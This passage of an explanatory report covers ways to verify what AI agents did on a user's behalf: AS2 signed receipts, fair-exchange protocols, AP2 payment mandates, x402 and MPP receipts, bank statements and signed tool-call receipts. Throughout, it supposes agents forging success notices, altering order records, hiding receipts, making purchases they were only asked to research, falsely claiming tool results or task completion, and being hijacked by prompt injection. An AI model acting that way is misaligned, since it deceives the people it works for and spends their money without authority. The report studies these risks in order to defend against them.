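Limiting the agent's permissions from the start is safer. Stripe's *Migrate from snapshot events to thin events* treats write access to webhook destinations as a separate permission on restricted keys. The shop can therefore give the agent a key that can issue refunds but cannot change where the notices go.

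An agent with both powers could replace the notice of a failed refund with a false notice of success. The webhook would then be no better evidence than the agent's self-report. The shop could still catch the false notice by listing its refunds every night with its own read-only key. This nightly check is also reasonable for a small shop that has no server to receive webhooks.

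## Signed receipts in business data exchange

A webhook with a shared-secret code can convince only the shop, and email has no signed receipt for a message that arrives. Companies that send each other orders and invoices have had a better receipt for two decades through AS2, a protocol specified in *MIME-Based Secure Peer-to-Peer Business Data Interchange Using HTTP, Applicability Statement 2 (AS2)* (Moberg and Drummond, 2005). The recipient of a document returns a digitally signed notice with a hash of what it received. The IETF, which develops internet standards, is now updating AS2. Its working group's charter, *Electronic Data Interchange-Internet Integration (ediint)*, describes AS2 as still "foundational in numerous production environments".

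### An order for 60 pairs

Suppose the shop's agent also restocks the boots, and orders 60 pairs for $3,600 from a manufacturer that takes orders over AS2. The shop and the manufacturer have already given each other their public keys. The operator's AS2 software sends the order:

1. The software computes a hash of the order, signs the order with the shop's private key and encrypts it for the manufacturer. It keeps a copy of the order, the hash and a message ID.
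2. It sends the order over HTTP and asks for a signed receipt.
3. The manufacturer's software decrypts the order, computes the hash again and checks the shop's signature.
4. It puts the message ID and its own hash into a receipt, signs the receipt with the manufacturer's private key and sends it back.
5. The operator's software checks that signature and compares the returned hash with the one it kept.

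The receipt for this order might include:

| Field | Value | Use to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Original-Message-ID | po-7731@boots.example | Finding the order that the receipt answers |
| Disposition | automatic-action/MDN-sent-automatically; processed | Seeing whether the manufacturer's software could handle the message |
| Received-content-MIC | [44 characters], sha-256 | Comparing the hashes |

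The manufacturer can return the receipt on the same connection or send it later to an address given in the order. That address doesn't have to belong to the machine that sent the order, so the shop could have receipts sent to its own server. But the operator's software writes the address into each order and could change it.

### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes match, somebody with the manufacturer's private key had this exact order. The manufacturer cannot plausibly say later that the order never came, or that it was for 16 pairs. This is *non-repudiation of receipt*, evidence that stops a recipient from denying it received a message. Moberg and Drummond describe it as a legal event that occurs only when the sender has checked the receipt's signature and compared the hashes. They leave its exact requirements to lawyers and trading partners. AS2 allows twelve combinations of signing,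 encryption and receipts, but only a signed, encrypted message with a signed receipt has all the protections.

The shop can use the receipt to check its agent. If the agent ordered 6 pairs and later changed its copy of the order to 60, the hash of that copy won't match the one in the receipt. The shop needs the original file for this check, because the receipt doesn't contain the quantity, and retyped text would probably give a different hash.

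The shop also has to know whose key signed the receipt. AS2 allows self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. An operator that handled the setup could create a key, label it with the manufacturer's name and forge receipts with it. The shop should therefore get the manufacturer's public key directly from the manufacturer.

Old hash methods are another weakness. The 2005 specification recommends SHA-1 and allows MD5, and researchers have since produced different files that share a hash under each method. A dishonest sender could in principle prepare two such orders, get a receipt for 60 pairs and later claim that it was for 600. *AS2 Specification Modernization* (Petta, 2026), a draft replacement for the 2005 specification, requires support for SHA-256.

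### "Processed" does not mean accepted

The manufacturer's software usually issues the receipt automatically, before anybody has decided whether to fill the order. The disposition line is also easy to misread:

| Disposition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| processed | The software handled the message without reporting a problem |
| processed/warning: duplicate-document | An identical message had already arrived |
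| processed/warning: authentication-failed, processing continued | The software could not confirm who sent the message but went ahead |
| processed/error: decryption-failed | The software could not decrypt the message |
| failed/failure: unsupported format | The software could not produce the kind of receipt the sender asked for |

AS2 requires a signed receipt even when the recipient's software cannot process the contents. An agent that looks only for a valid signature and the word "processed" could therefore report success for an order that the manufacturer couldn't open.

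The HTTP success code confirms only the transfer, so Moberg and Drummond tell servers to return it even when decryption fails. If the receipt will follow later, Petta advises the server to return the code as soon as the last byte arrives, without waiting to decrypt the message, check its signature or save it.

Companies use separate business documents to say what they will do about an order. In X12, the usual American format, a *functional acknowledgement* shows whether the order followed the format's rules. In a *purchase order acknowledgement*, the supplier accepts the order, rejects it or asks to change it. The equivalent in EDIFACT, an international format, is the *order response*. The manufacturer might accept 48 pairs and offer the other 12 in June. It can send this reply as a signed AS2 message and ask the shop for a receipt.

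| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| AS2 receipt marked "processed", with a matching hash | The manufacturer's system received this order |
| Functional acknowledgement | The order was in a valid format |
| Purchase order acknowledgement | The manufacturer agreed to supply 48 pairs |
| Shipping notice | The manufacturer says it has sent the boots |
| The shop's own count | The boots arrived |

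An agent that has only the AS2 receipt and reports "the manufacturer confirmed our order" is claiming too much.

### Who signs last

The manufacturer receives the whole order before it signs anything. AS2 software is not supposed to let its users refuse to send a signed receipt, but a manufacturer can alter the software or disconnect it. If leather prices are rising, the manufacturer could withhold the receipt for a week and then either fill the order or claim that the order never arrived.

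Moberg and Drummond let trading partners decide what a missing receipt means, but expect that if their agreement requires a receipt, they will usually not treat a transaction as valid without one. A manufacturer then can't hold a shop to an order that the manufacturer never acknowledged. But a manufacturer that regrets its price can get out of the deal by withholding the receipt.

Changing the sequence doesn't solve the problem. If the manufacturer signs before it can read the order, the shop can keep the receipt and never send the order. If the shop has to acknowledge the receipt, it can withhold that acknowledgement instead.

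Computer scientists call this the problem of *fair exchange*, in which either both parties get what they want or neither does. Even and Yacobi argued in 1980 that no protocol between two parties can guarantee it if they don't trust each other. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in *Fair Exchange*, quote their argument, which was about signing contracts. Applied to the boots, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose a protocol does guarantee a fair exchange, and the two sides send each other messages in turn.
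2. After some message, say the seventh, the shop has a usable receipt for the first time. The manufacturer must have sent that message, because the shop learns nothing new from its own.
3. After some other message, the manufacturer can read the order for the first time. The shop must have sent that one, so it can't be the seventh. Say it is the sixth.
4. After the sixth message, the manufacturer has the order and the shop has no receipt. If the manufacturer stops there, the exchange is unfair, so the protocol did not guarantee fairness after all.

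Adding messages or stronger cryptography doesn't help, because one side still gets what it needs first. Rabin independently made a similar argument about two people exchanging secrets.

Pagnia and Gärtner showed in 1999 that the problem remains even when nobody cheats, if a computer can crash and messages can take any length of time. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in a later paper also called *Fair Exchange*, explain that a waiting party cannot tell a slow network from a partner that has stopped. A shop that gives up after an hour may miss a receipt that arrives a minute later, but without a time limit it may wait forever.

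The 1999 proof uses a related problem called *consensus*, in which computers have to agree on a value. A 1985 result showed that no procedure without random choices can guarantee consensus on such a network if even one computer may crash. Pagnia and Gärtner showed that two computers with a fair exchange protocol could use it to reach consensus, so no such protocol can exist on such a network either.

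Torabi Dashti and Mauw point out that neither result implies the other. Even and Yacobi's argument concerns deliberate withholding and applies even if every message arrives promptly. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) also proved that, in networks with known time limits, fair exchange requires a participant whom all the others trust in advance.

These results rule out a guarantee, but exchanges can still succeed nearly every time. Two parties can reduce the risk without outside help by revealing their items in small pieces, so one who cheats gains only a slight lead. This takes many messages, and most practical remedies use a trusted third party instead.

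### A third party that holds the key

The simplest remedy is for both sides to give their items to the third party, which checks them and passes them on. The third party then has to handle every document, and a failure or break-in there would affect everyone who uses it.

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, gave the third party a smaller job. In their design, it handles only the key to the message:

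1. The shop encrypts the order with a new key and sends the locked text, signed, to the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer signs a receipt for the locked text, which it cannot read yet.
3. The shop gives the key to the third party.
4. The third party signs a record containing the key and puts it where both sides can fetch it.

To prove that the manufacturer received the order, the shop needs both the receipt for the locked text and the third party's record of the key. If the shop takes the receipt but never hands over the key, it has no proof. Once it hands over the key, the manufacturer can read the order and can no longer withhold the evidence.

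The third party doesn't see the order, so it can't tell whether the key is the right one. If the shop supplies the wrong key, the encrypted text decrypts to gibberish, and the shop can prove only that the manufacturer received gibberish. Even with the right key, the evidence shows only that the manufacturer could have read the order, since it may never have fetched the key.

In *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, Bella and Paulson used a theorem prover to verify that the protocol provides valid evidence and is fair.

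### A third party for disputes only

The third party in that design still takes part in every exchange. Zhou and Gollmann's *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (1997) describes a variant that involves the third party only when one side can't get its evidence from the other. Such protocols are called *optimistic* because their designers expect most exchanges to go well.

Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a general form with four messages, in which each side first commits itself and then hands over its item. The shop would send the order in a form that only the third party could unlock, and the manufacturer would reply with a signed promise of a receipt. The shop would then send the readable order, and the manufacturer would send the final receipt. What a party can do about a missing message depends on how far they have got:

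| Missing message | Who is waiting | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Locked order | Manufacturer | Walk away, since it has promised nothing |
| Promise of a receipt | Shop | Ask the third party to cancel the exchange |
| Readable order | Manufacturer | Ask the third party to unlock the order |
| Final receipt | Shop | Ask the third party for the receipt or a substitute |

The two sides may make conflicting requests. If the shop cancels and the manufacturer asks an hour later for the order to be unlocked, the third party has to refuse. It must therefore keep records of disputed exchanges almost indefinitely.

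Asokan, Shoup and Waidner's *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* presents a protocol that lets either side end the exchange fairly at any time by contacting the third party. Earlier optimistic protocols relied on time limits, which could leave one side waiting if they were too long or expose the other to cheating if they were too short.

The protocol from Asokan and colleagues gives the injured party the other side's actual signature, whereas some earlier protocols gave it only a statement that the other side owed it something. Each side encrypts its signature for the third party and proves that the encrypted text contains the signature, without revealing it.

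Such a third party can help only if it can supply the missing item or cancel the one already sent. It can use the manufacturer's signed promise to issue a receipt, but it can't supply 60 pairs of boots. These protocols can therefore settle whether the manufacturer received the order, but not whether the manufacturer filled the order.

### Registered delivery under EU law

The EU's 2014 eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, gives this kind of third party a legal role. An *electronic registered delivery service* carries data between two parties and provides evidence that one sent it and the other received it. A *qualified* service must meet stricter rules, and a national supervisor must grant its provider qualified status.

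The provider of a qualified service must identify the sender with a high level of confidence, and identify the addressee before delivering the message. It must also protect the data with a signature or seal that reveals any change, and record the times of sending and receipt with a qualified timestamp.

If the shop sends its order this way, a court in the EU will presume that the data are intact, that the identified sender sent them, that the identified addressee received them, and that the recorded times are accurate. A manufacturer that denies receiving the order would have to produce evidence against the record. Records from other registered delivery services don't carry this presumption, but a court can't reject them merely because they are electronic.

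Because the provider makes the record, the manufacturer can't receive the order and then withhold the evidence. But the presumption doesn't cover whether the manufacturer read the order, accepted it or shipped anything. The record would normally identify the shop as the sender, so it also wouldn't show whether the agent had permission to buy 60 pairs.

### When the agent gets no receipt

Most agents will deal with services that use none of these remedies. Suppose the agent orders the boots through the manufacturer's website, and the connection breaks before a receipt arrives. The order may have been lost, the manufacturer may have rejected it, or the manufacturer may already be packing the boots. The agent can accurately report "I sent the order at 10:02 and have had no reply". The evidence doesn't support either "I ordered the boots" or "the order failed".

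The agent also has to decide whether to reorder when no receipt arrives. Suppose that out of every 1,000 orders, 20 get lost on the way and another 10 reach the manufacturer but produce no receipt. If the agent reorders every time a receipt is missing, it risks buying the boots twice in a third of those cases, because the manufacturer already has the first order.

AS2 senders can avoid this by resending the same message with the same ID. Under Petta's draft, the recipient must not treat the repeat as a new message and should return the original receipt if it still has it. Resending may therefore deliver a lost order or recover a lost receipt without causing a second purchase. The draft suggests increasing the wait between attempts, for example from 5 minutes to 10, 20 and 40.

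Many payment services offer similar protection through an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request and reuses when resending it. The operator's software should save the label before sending the request, because an agent that restarts without it may generate a new label and place a second order.

Resending doesn't help if the manufacturer is deliberately withholding the receipt. The draft advises against automatic retries once the recipient's server has returned a final success code, even though a receipt due later may still be missing. In either case, the shop should check its bank account and ask the manufacturer for a confirmation, using contact details it already has. A $3,600 charge from the manufacturer would be good evidence that it acted on the order, but a missing charge would be weak evidence that it hadn't if it normally invoices a month later.

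If the shop doubts the agent's statement that no receipt came, it can ask the manufacturer for a copy and check the signature and hash directly.

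## Receipts for purchases made by agents

AS2 works between companies that have exchanged keys and agreed on terms in advance. A person whose agent buys a shirt from an unfamiliar retailer has done neither. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for purchases like this. AP2 gives the retailer signed evidence of what the buyer allowed and gives the buyer's side signed receipts.

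Suppose Maya tells her agent to buy a plain blue shirt for less than $30, then goes to work. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the purchase among five roles:

- The *shopping agent* finds the shirt and places the order.
- The *merchant* sells the shirt.
- The *merchant payment processor* handles the payment for the merchant.
- The *credential provider* supplies the means of payment. Here it is Maya's digital wallet.
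- The *trusted surface* is a screen that shows Maya what the agent wants her to approve and asks for her consent. It must run on ordinary software, without a language model.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks an agent. The protocol therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker and uses ordinary code for all the checking.

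### Buying the shirt

A *mandate* is a signed statement of what the agent is authorised to buy or pay. AP2 uses a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. A mandate is *open* while it only sets limits, and *closed* once it covers a particular order.

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which lists acceptable shirts and merchants, and an open payment mandate with a maximum of $29.99.
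2. The trusted surface shows Maya both mandates, checks her fingerprint and signs them. Each contains the agent's public key, so nobody without the matching private key can use them.
3. The merchant writes up the order for a $28 shirt, called the checkout, signs it and sends it to the agent.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to Maya's wallet. The wallet checks them against her limits and releases a payment token, which stands in for her card number.
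6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks them and starts the payment.
7. The processor checks the payment mandates and issues a payment receipt. The merchant issues a checkout receipt.

If Maya is available when the order is ready, she can approve it on the trusted surface. The closed mandates then record her approval directly, and the agent doesn't need open mandates.

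| Document | Who signs it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Agent |
| Open mandates | Trusted surface, with Maya's key or the agent provider's | Agent, which later shows them to the companies that check them |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | Merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | Agent | Wallet, processor and sometimes the card network |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Agent |
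| Payment receipt | Processor | Agent, wallet and sometimes the card network |

If the wallet rejects the payment mandate, it has to send the agent a payment receipt with the error.

### How hashes link the documents

Most of these documents contain a hash of an earlier one:

| Document | Hashes it contains |
|---|---|
| Open payment mandate | Open checkout mandate |
| Closed checkout mandate | Signed checkout, open checkout mandate |
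| Closed payment mandate | Signed checkout, open payment mandate |
| Checkout receipt | Closed checkout mandate |
| Payment receipt | Closed payment mandate |

The two closed mandates contain the same hash of the signed checkout. The payment mandate also uses this hash as the transaction number. If the merchant later changed the price in its copy of the checkout from $28 to $38, the hash of that copy would no longer match the wallet's.

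This design also keeps the wallet from learning what Maya is buying, though it learns that she is paying this merchant $28. The wallet company could try to find out by hashing every likely order until one matched. AP2 therefore calls for merchants to use a signature method that includes a random value, so that identical orders give different hashes.

Under AP2, a receipt for a successful checkout has a status, the issuer's name, the time, an order number and the hash of the mandate. A payment receipt has a payment number instead of an order number, and may also have reference numbers from the processor and the card network. Neither has standard fields for the price or the goods, so Maya needs the matching mandate to find out what a receipt is for.

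"Success" on a checkout receipt means only that the merchant has accepted the mandate. The merchant issues the receipt at that point, which may be days before it packs the shirt. An agent with this receipt can accurately report that the merchant accepted the order, but not that the shirt is on its way.

### When the merchant doesn't answer

While Maya is at work, the agent can sign orders for her, so a confused or hijacked agent might use one pair of open mandates to buy several shirts. To prevent this, AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives a rejection receipt for the last attempt.

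If the connection breaks after the agent has sent the order, the agent must not use the same mandates with another merchant until it gets a receipt with the status "Error", signed by whoever rejected the mandate. If a merchant rejects the order and Maya's card is charged anyway, that signed receipt is good evidence for her.

The agent's own software has to enforce this rule. AP2 requires ordinary code to keep the language model from accessing the receipts, since the model could otherwise invent a rejection and try again. Wallets, card networks and processors are allowed but not required to refuse a second order under the same mandate. An operator that rewrote its software could therefore order from two merchants at once, and neither merchant would have any reason to know about the other.

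A merchant that never answers can also delay an honest agent. Maya could sign new mandates, but she should first check her wallet to see whether the payment went through. AP2 recommends that open mandates last only as long as the task needs, and the ones in its worked example expire after an hour.

Some mandates allow repeat purchases, such as one a month for a year. The company checking such a mandate has to keep count of the earlier purchases and, if Maya also set a total budget, add up what the agent has spent.

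### Checks in a dispute

If Maya disputes the charge, someone has to bring together both mandates and both receipts. AP2 then requires these checks:

1. Verify the signatures on the checkout mandate, and check that the order is within the limits in the open one.
2. Compute the hash of the signed checkout again, without relying on the hash in the mandate.
3. Check that the checkout receipt contains the hash of the closed checkout mandate.
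4. Verify the payment mandate, and check that it refers to the same checkout.
5. Check that the payment receipt contains the hash of the closed payment mandate.

If everything matches, the documents are evidence of what Maya and each company saw. They can show whether the order was for a blue or green shirt and whether the agreed price was $28 or $38, but not whether the shirt arrived or whether Maya read the screen before pressing her finger to it.

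As with AS2 receipts, the checks need the original files, and even a change in spacing can make them fail. Companies may need to verify a mandate months later, after several systems have copied it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a standard for shopping through agents. Its *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which describes how to use AP2 within UCP, deals with such changes by specifying one exact way to write out the data.

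### Getting the records without the agent

The merchant sends the checkout receipt only to the agent. If the agent bought the wrong shirt, it could withhold the receipt from Maya and tell her that the shop had sold out. The payment receipt goes to the wallet as well as the agent, and the wallet is supposed to store it, so Maya can learn about the payment without asking the agent.

The wallet's copy of the closed payment mandate lists the merchant, the amount and the card, but not the goods. For those, Maya needs the signed checkout. She can safely accept it from an agent she distrusts, because she (or more likely some software) can compute its hash and compare it with the transaction number in the wallet's copy. If they match, the checkout is the one this payment was for. An agent that made two purchases also can't hide one by handing over only one checkout, because the wallet should have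 two payment receipts.

If the agent has no checkout to hand over, Maya can ask the merchant for it and quote the transaction number. AP2 suggests that an automatic way to do this would be very useful, but version 0.2 doesn't define one. It also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how an owner can get them. A wallet could delete the receipt after a month, or have no page where customers can see it.

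AP2 also allows the agent's provider to supply the wallet. That provider would then have both copies of the payment receipt, so Maya would do better to ask the merchant and look at her bank account.

### The shirt that nobody asked the agent to buy

AP2 works well when the owner wants to buy something. In a harder case, a user asked an agent only to find a shirt, and the agent bought one for $30. There were three accurate records, but they didn't connect the charge to the task.

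Aashis Luitel, who gave this example, explains in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) that part of the difficulty is matching the records. The retailer may recognise the agent's provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may identify the customer by a different label. Even after investigators match all the records to one purchase, they still need evidence that the user authorised the agent for that task.

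AP2 helps in some versions of this case:

| Situation | What happens under AP2 |
|---|---|
| Maya has signed no mandate, and the merchant requires one | The merchant refuses the order |
| Maya signed a mandate for a similar shirt earlier, and it is still valid and unused | The order passes every check |
| The agent's provider signs a mandate without asking Maya | The order passes every check |
| The merchant also accepts ordinary orders with a saved card | The agent can buy the shirt without AP2 |

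AP2 prevents a purchase when there is no mandate, which is better than having a receipt for it. The merchant must have a valid checkout mandate before completing the order, and the agent can't sign one for Maya unless she has approved an open mandate containing the agent's key.

An old mandate that is still valid is more troublesome. Suppose that on Monday Maya signed a mandate, valid for a week, to buy a shirt for less than $30, and the agent found nothing suitable. On Thursday she asks it only to look. If the agent buys a shirt anyway, the documents will show that Maya authorised exactly this kind of purchase. The dates support her account a little, since she signed three days before the order. But the only record of Thursday's instruction is the provider's, as in Luitel's example.

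Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that other companies can check. For the shirt, the agent could search for 15 minutes but couldn't buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve the limits and the provider would sign them. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, so a mandate could include "buy nothing". That alone wouldn't help Maya, because the agent chooses which mandates to present and could show the merchant Monday's. She would have to cancel the old mandate, or the companies checking it would need to know about the new one. AP2 recommends that agents let their users manage active mandates, but this again relies on the agent's own software.

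AP2 lets Maya's approval be signed either with her own payment credential, such as one issued by her bank, or by the agent's provider. In the second case, as UCP explains, the merchant trusts that the provider's signature implies the user's consent. The provider has to keep its signing key away from the agent, which guards against a confused model but not against a dishonest provider. A mandate signed this way is the provider's statement that Maya agreed, much like the shared-secret entries in an operator's log, although outsiders can verify who made it.

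The agent's provider can also avoid mandates. Under UCP, AP2 applies only if the merchant and the agent's platform both declare support for it. Once they have, neither can go back to an ordinary checkout for that order. But a platform that never declares support can still place ordinary orders with any merchant that accepts them.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

A bill in the US Senate, S. 5051, would regulate agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, agents would have to follow their users' instructions and expectations and keep auditable records in real time. Users could not waive these duties. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that break the rules.

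The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), would let users ask to see the records of what an agent did for them. It would also bar an agent from acting in a way "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". Buying the shirt would clearly break that rule, but to prove it, Maya would need the instruction she gave. That instruction is most likely to be in the agent's own records, which an operator willing to rewrite its logs could also rewrite.

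The bill would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegation and for auditable records. These standards might eventually include signed receipts from merchants. Fortune reports that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction, the agent's actions, and the records of the retailer and the payment service.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also has no rule for sharing losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation, and that it doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. Better records would help Maya prove that she had told the agent not to buy the shirt, but she might still be legally required to pay for it.

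The June draft applies to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month, so it might not cover an order from a small shirt retailer.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on July 21, 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill's official record, last updated in late July, lists no further action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

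### Receipts in x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol

Other schemes for agent payments have simpler receipts. x402 lets software pay for web content and services, often in very small amounts and usually over a blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions. It takes its name from HTTP's code 402, "Payment Required". x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension for sellers. Suppose an agent requests weather data that costs a tenth of a cent:

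1. The seller's server answers with code 402 and a signed offer, which gives the price, the address to pay and an expiry time, five minutes later by default.
2. The agent pays.
3. The server sends the data with code 200 and a signed receipt, which gives the web address of the data, the payer's wallet address, the payment network and the time.

x402 describes the receipt as proof of delivery, but that is too strong. The extension signs it automatically when the server answers with code 200, and the receipt contains no hash of the data. A server could send an empty file and a perfectly valid receipt.

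The receipt also omits the price, so the owner has to keep the offer with it. Sellers can include the blockchain transaction's identifier in the receipt, which would let the owner look up the payment directly, but the default setting leaves it out for privacy. The owner can still search the ledger for payments from their own wallet around the time of the purchase, which is useful because the signed receipt goes to the agent rather than the owner.

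If the seller publishes its public key on its website, the owner should save a copy of the key with the receipt. The seller can remove the key later, and then nobody could check the signature against the site.

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) has an even simpler receipt. MPP's *Receipts* describes a short record that the server can return, with the payment method, a reference number, the time and the status "success". The record is ordinary text, encoded as a long string of letters and numbers that looks like a signature. Because it is unsigned, an agent could write one without paying anybody.

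An MPP receipt is worth keeping for its reference number. On Tempo, one of the payment networks that MPP supports, this can be a transaction hash, which can be used to look up the payment in the network's records. For a payment through Stripe, it identifies a record in the merchant's Stripe account, so the buyer would usually have to ask the merchant about it. A missing receipt is weak evidence that a payment failed, because servers don't have to send one even when the payment succeeds.

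### Card and bank statements

A card statement lists a date, an amount and a merchant's name, but rarely the goods. It has two advantages over all these receipts. It shows how much the owner paid, and the owner can get it from their bank without the agent's help. Maya should read it in her bank's app, since an agent could edit a downloaded copy.

| Record | Who makes it | Signed | Shows the price | How the owner can get it without the agent |
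|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 checkout receipt | Merchant | Yes | Only with the signed checkout | Ask the merchant |
| AP2 payment receipt | Processor | Yes | Only with the payment mandate | Ask the wallet |
| x402 receipt | Seller's server | Yes | Only with the offer | Ask the seller, or search the ledger |
| MPP receipt | Seller's server | No | No | Ask the seller |
| Card statement | Owner's bank | Not usually | Yes | Log in to the bank |

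If the agent reports "I found a shirt but didn't buy it" and the statement shows a $28 charge from that merchant, the report is probably false. Maya should still rule out an order of her own, or one by somebody else who uses the card. She could also misidentify the merchant, because the statement may show the name of a parent company or a marketplace rather than the shop she knows.

If the agent reports that it bought the shirt but no charge appears, she should wait before concluding anything. Some merchants charge only when they ship, and the agent may have used another card or a gift balance. A pending charge can also change or vanish before it becomes final. If she has checked every card and balance and still finds no charge after two weeks, that is strong evidence that the agent didn't complete the purchase.

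A card statement can't show whether Maya wanted the shirt, and it may not show how many orders there were. A merchant that ships one order in two parcels may charge the card twice, so two $28 charges could come from one order or from a duplicate purchase. An AP2 payment receipt can help because it refers to a particular mandate and may include the card network's reference number, which the bank can match to a charge.

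### How far adoption has got

Merchants and wallets can build AP2 into their systems now, but few owners are likely to get receipts from it yet. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, where two working groups are to continue standardising it. AP2 comes with sample software for card payments, x402 payments and Android phones. Neither the version 0.2 specification nor UCP's page on mandates gives figures for merchants or purchases.

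The specification is also unsettled in places. UCP notes that one part of version 0.2 requires a signature method that uses randomness, while another accepts any method if the order itself contains enough randomness. Software that enforces the first rule could reject checkouts from a merchant that follows the second.

Even a merchant that accepts mandates may not return AP2's receipts through UCP. The August 2026 version of UCP's extension has a field for the merchant's signature on the checkout and another for the checkout mandate, but none for either receipt. The merchant and the agent's provider would have to arrange separately for the receipts to be returned.

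Under UCP, merchants list what they support in a public file on their websites, so Maya can check in advance whether a merchant supports AP2 mandates. If AP2 isn't listed, a missing AP2 receipt isn't evidence of whether the agent bought the shirt, and she should rely on the merchant's order page and her bank.

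## Signed responses from tools and APIs

AP2 covers purchases, but agents also do other things, such as changing a booking or updating an address. An agent usually does this by calling a *tool*, a function that other software carries out on request. The tool often uses an API, the interface through which programs use a company's service. In 2026, several developers proposed signing a record of every tool call.

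Most of the proposed records contain the tool's name, a time, and hashes of the request and the result. The important difference between them is who holds the signing key, because a signature is evidence only of what the key holder was willing to state.

### Receipts from the agent's own software

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* gives the signing key to the runtime, the software that makes the calls for the language model. The runtime uses its receipts to check the model's answers. If the model writes "you have 5 emails from Alice" and the receipt records 3, the runtime flags the claim.

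Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Refers to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Reports "nothing found" when the tool found something | 91.3% |
| Gets a fact from the tool wrong | 89.1% |
| Gets a count wrong | 87.6% |
| Presents a guess as something the tool returned | 82.3% |
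| Cites a web page that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error, which were equally common, average about 87%. Both figures are far higher than the 45% caught by asking the model twice and comparing its answers. The errors in the test were planted, and real ones may be subtler.

In Basu's definition, each receipt's shared-secret code covers the tool's name, the hashes and the time, but not the result count or the extracted facts, which the runtime compares with the answer. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change a result count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the code. The hash of the output would expose the change only if the operator had kept the original output.

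*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) uses the runtime's records to block false claims of success. An agent can declare a task complete only if it can tie every required part of its answer to a valid record. In 288 test cases where the agent should have kept working, this check never let it stop, while an existing checking program let it stop in 252. The check also let the agent finish all 36 tasks that were complete.

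An agent can cite a genuine record for the wrong claim, such as by reporting a refund on order 5512 and citing the receipt for order 5511. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that ties each claim to its source and to the run that produced it. The system detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to substitute material from elsewhere.

Both systems assume that the software recording the calls is honest. Liu notes that a malicious recorder could invent a consistent set of records, so these methods, like Basu's receipts, give little assurance to a shop that distrusts the operator.

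### Receipts from a proxy

A *proxy* is a program that passes messages between the agent and the tool. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes Acta, a format in which the proxy checks each call against a policy and signs its decision. The operator usually runs the proxy. Similarly, in Agent Receipts, an open format from the developer Otto Jongerius, the agent's platform holds the signing key, according to Figuera.

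Anyone can check these signatures with the public key, which is an improvement on a shared-secret code. An operator that has handed over a signed receipt can't later change its account without being detected. But it can still sign a false receipt, so the signature is better evidence against the operator than for it.

An Acta receipt with the decision "allow" shows only that the policy permitted the refund, though it is easy to misread as proof that the refund was issued. If someone needs to know what happened, Farley recommends creating a separate receipt after the tool responds.

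Each Acta receipt can include a hash of the previous one, which links the receipts in a chain. Suppose the proxy signs 40 receipts on Monday, and the last one records a second refund of $142. If the operator removes receipt 20, the hash in receipt 21 no longer matches the receipt before it. But the operator can remove receipt 40 and the other 39 will still pass every check. The shop can detect that removal only if it already has a signed count and the hash of the final receipt, stored where the operator can't change them.

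An Acta receipt can also contain a statement signed by an outside party, such as a payment processor. Farley treats this as independent evidence only if the reader gets the outside party's key separately and knows that the operator doesn't control it. Even then, the statement isn't tied to the particular decision, and an operator could attach the same one to many receipts.

### Receipts that the agent and its caller sign

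xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, proposes two signatures. The agent that used the tool signs the receipt, and the *caller*, the party that gave the agent the task, can sign the same text. The caller's private key never leaves its own system.

If the shop is the caller, its signature shows that it accepted this record of a task it had delegated. That could help settle whether the shop authorised the refund, which a processor's record can't show. But the caller may be another agent run by the same operator, in which case both signatures come from that operator.

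Neither signature comes from the counterparty. The receipt's "success" field is true if the call met the agent's own criterion, so the field is a signed self-report. The signed text also identifies the tool only by name. A tool called "refund" could be the processor's live service, its test environment or a program written by the operator.

The startup Action State has tools that let each company keep its own signed history. Gillin (2026) explains in *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* that a buyer can record what it requested and paid, and a provider can record what it accepted and reported delivering. Comparing the two histories can reveal conflicts or gaps. If the provider takes part, its history is a counterparty record. Steven Mih, Action State's founder, acknowledges that preserving a record doesn't make it accurate or complete.

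### Receipts from the service

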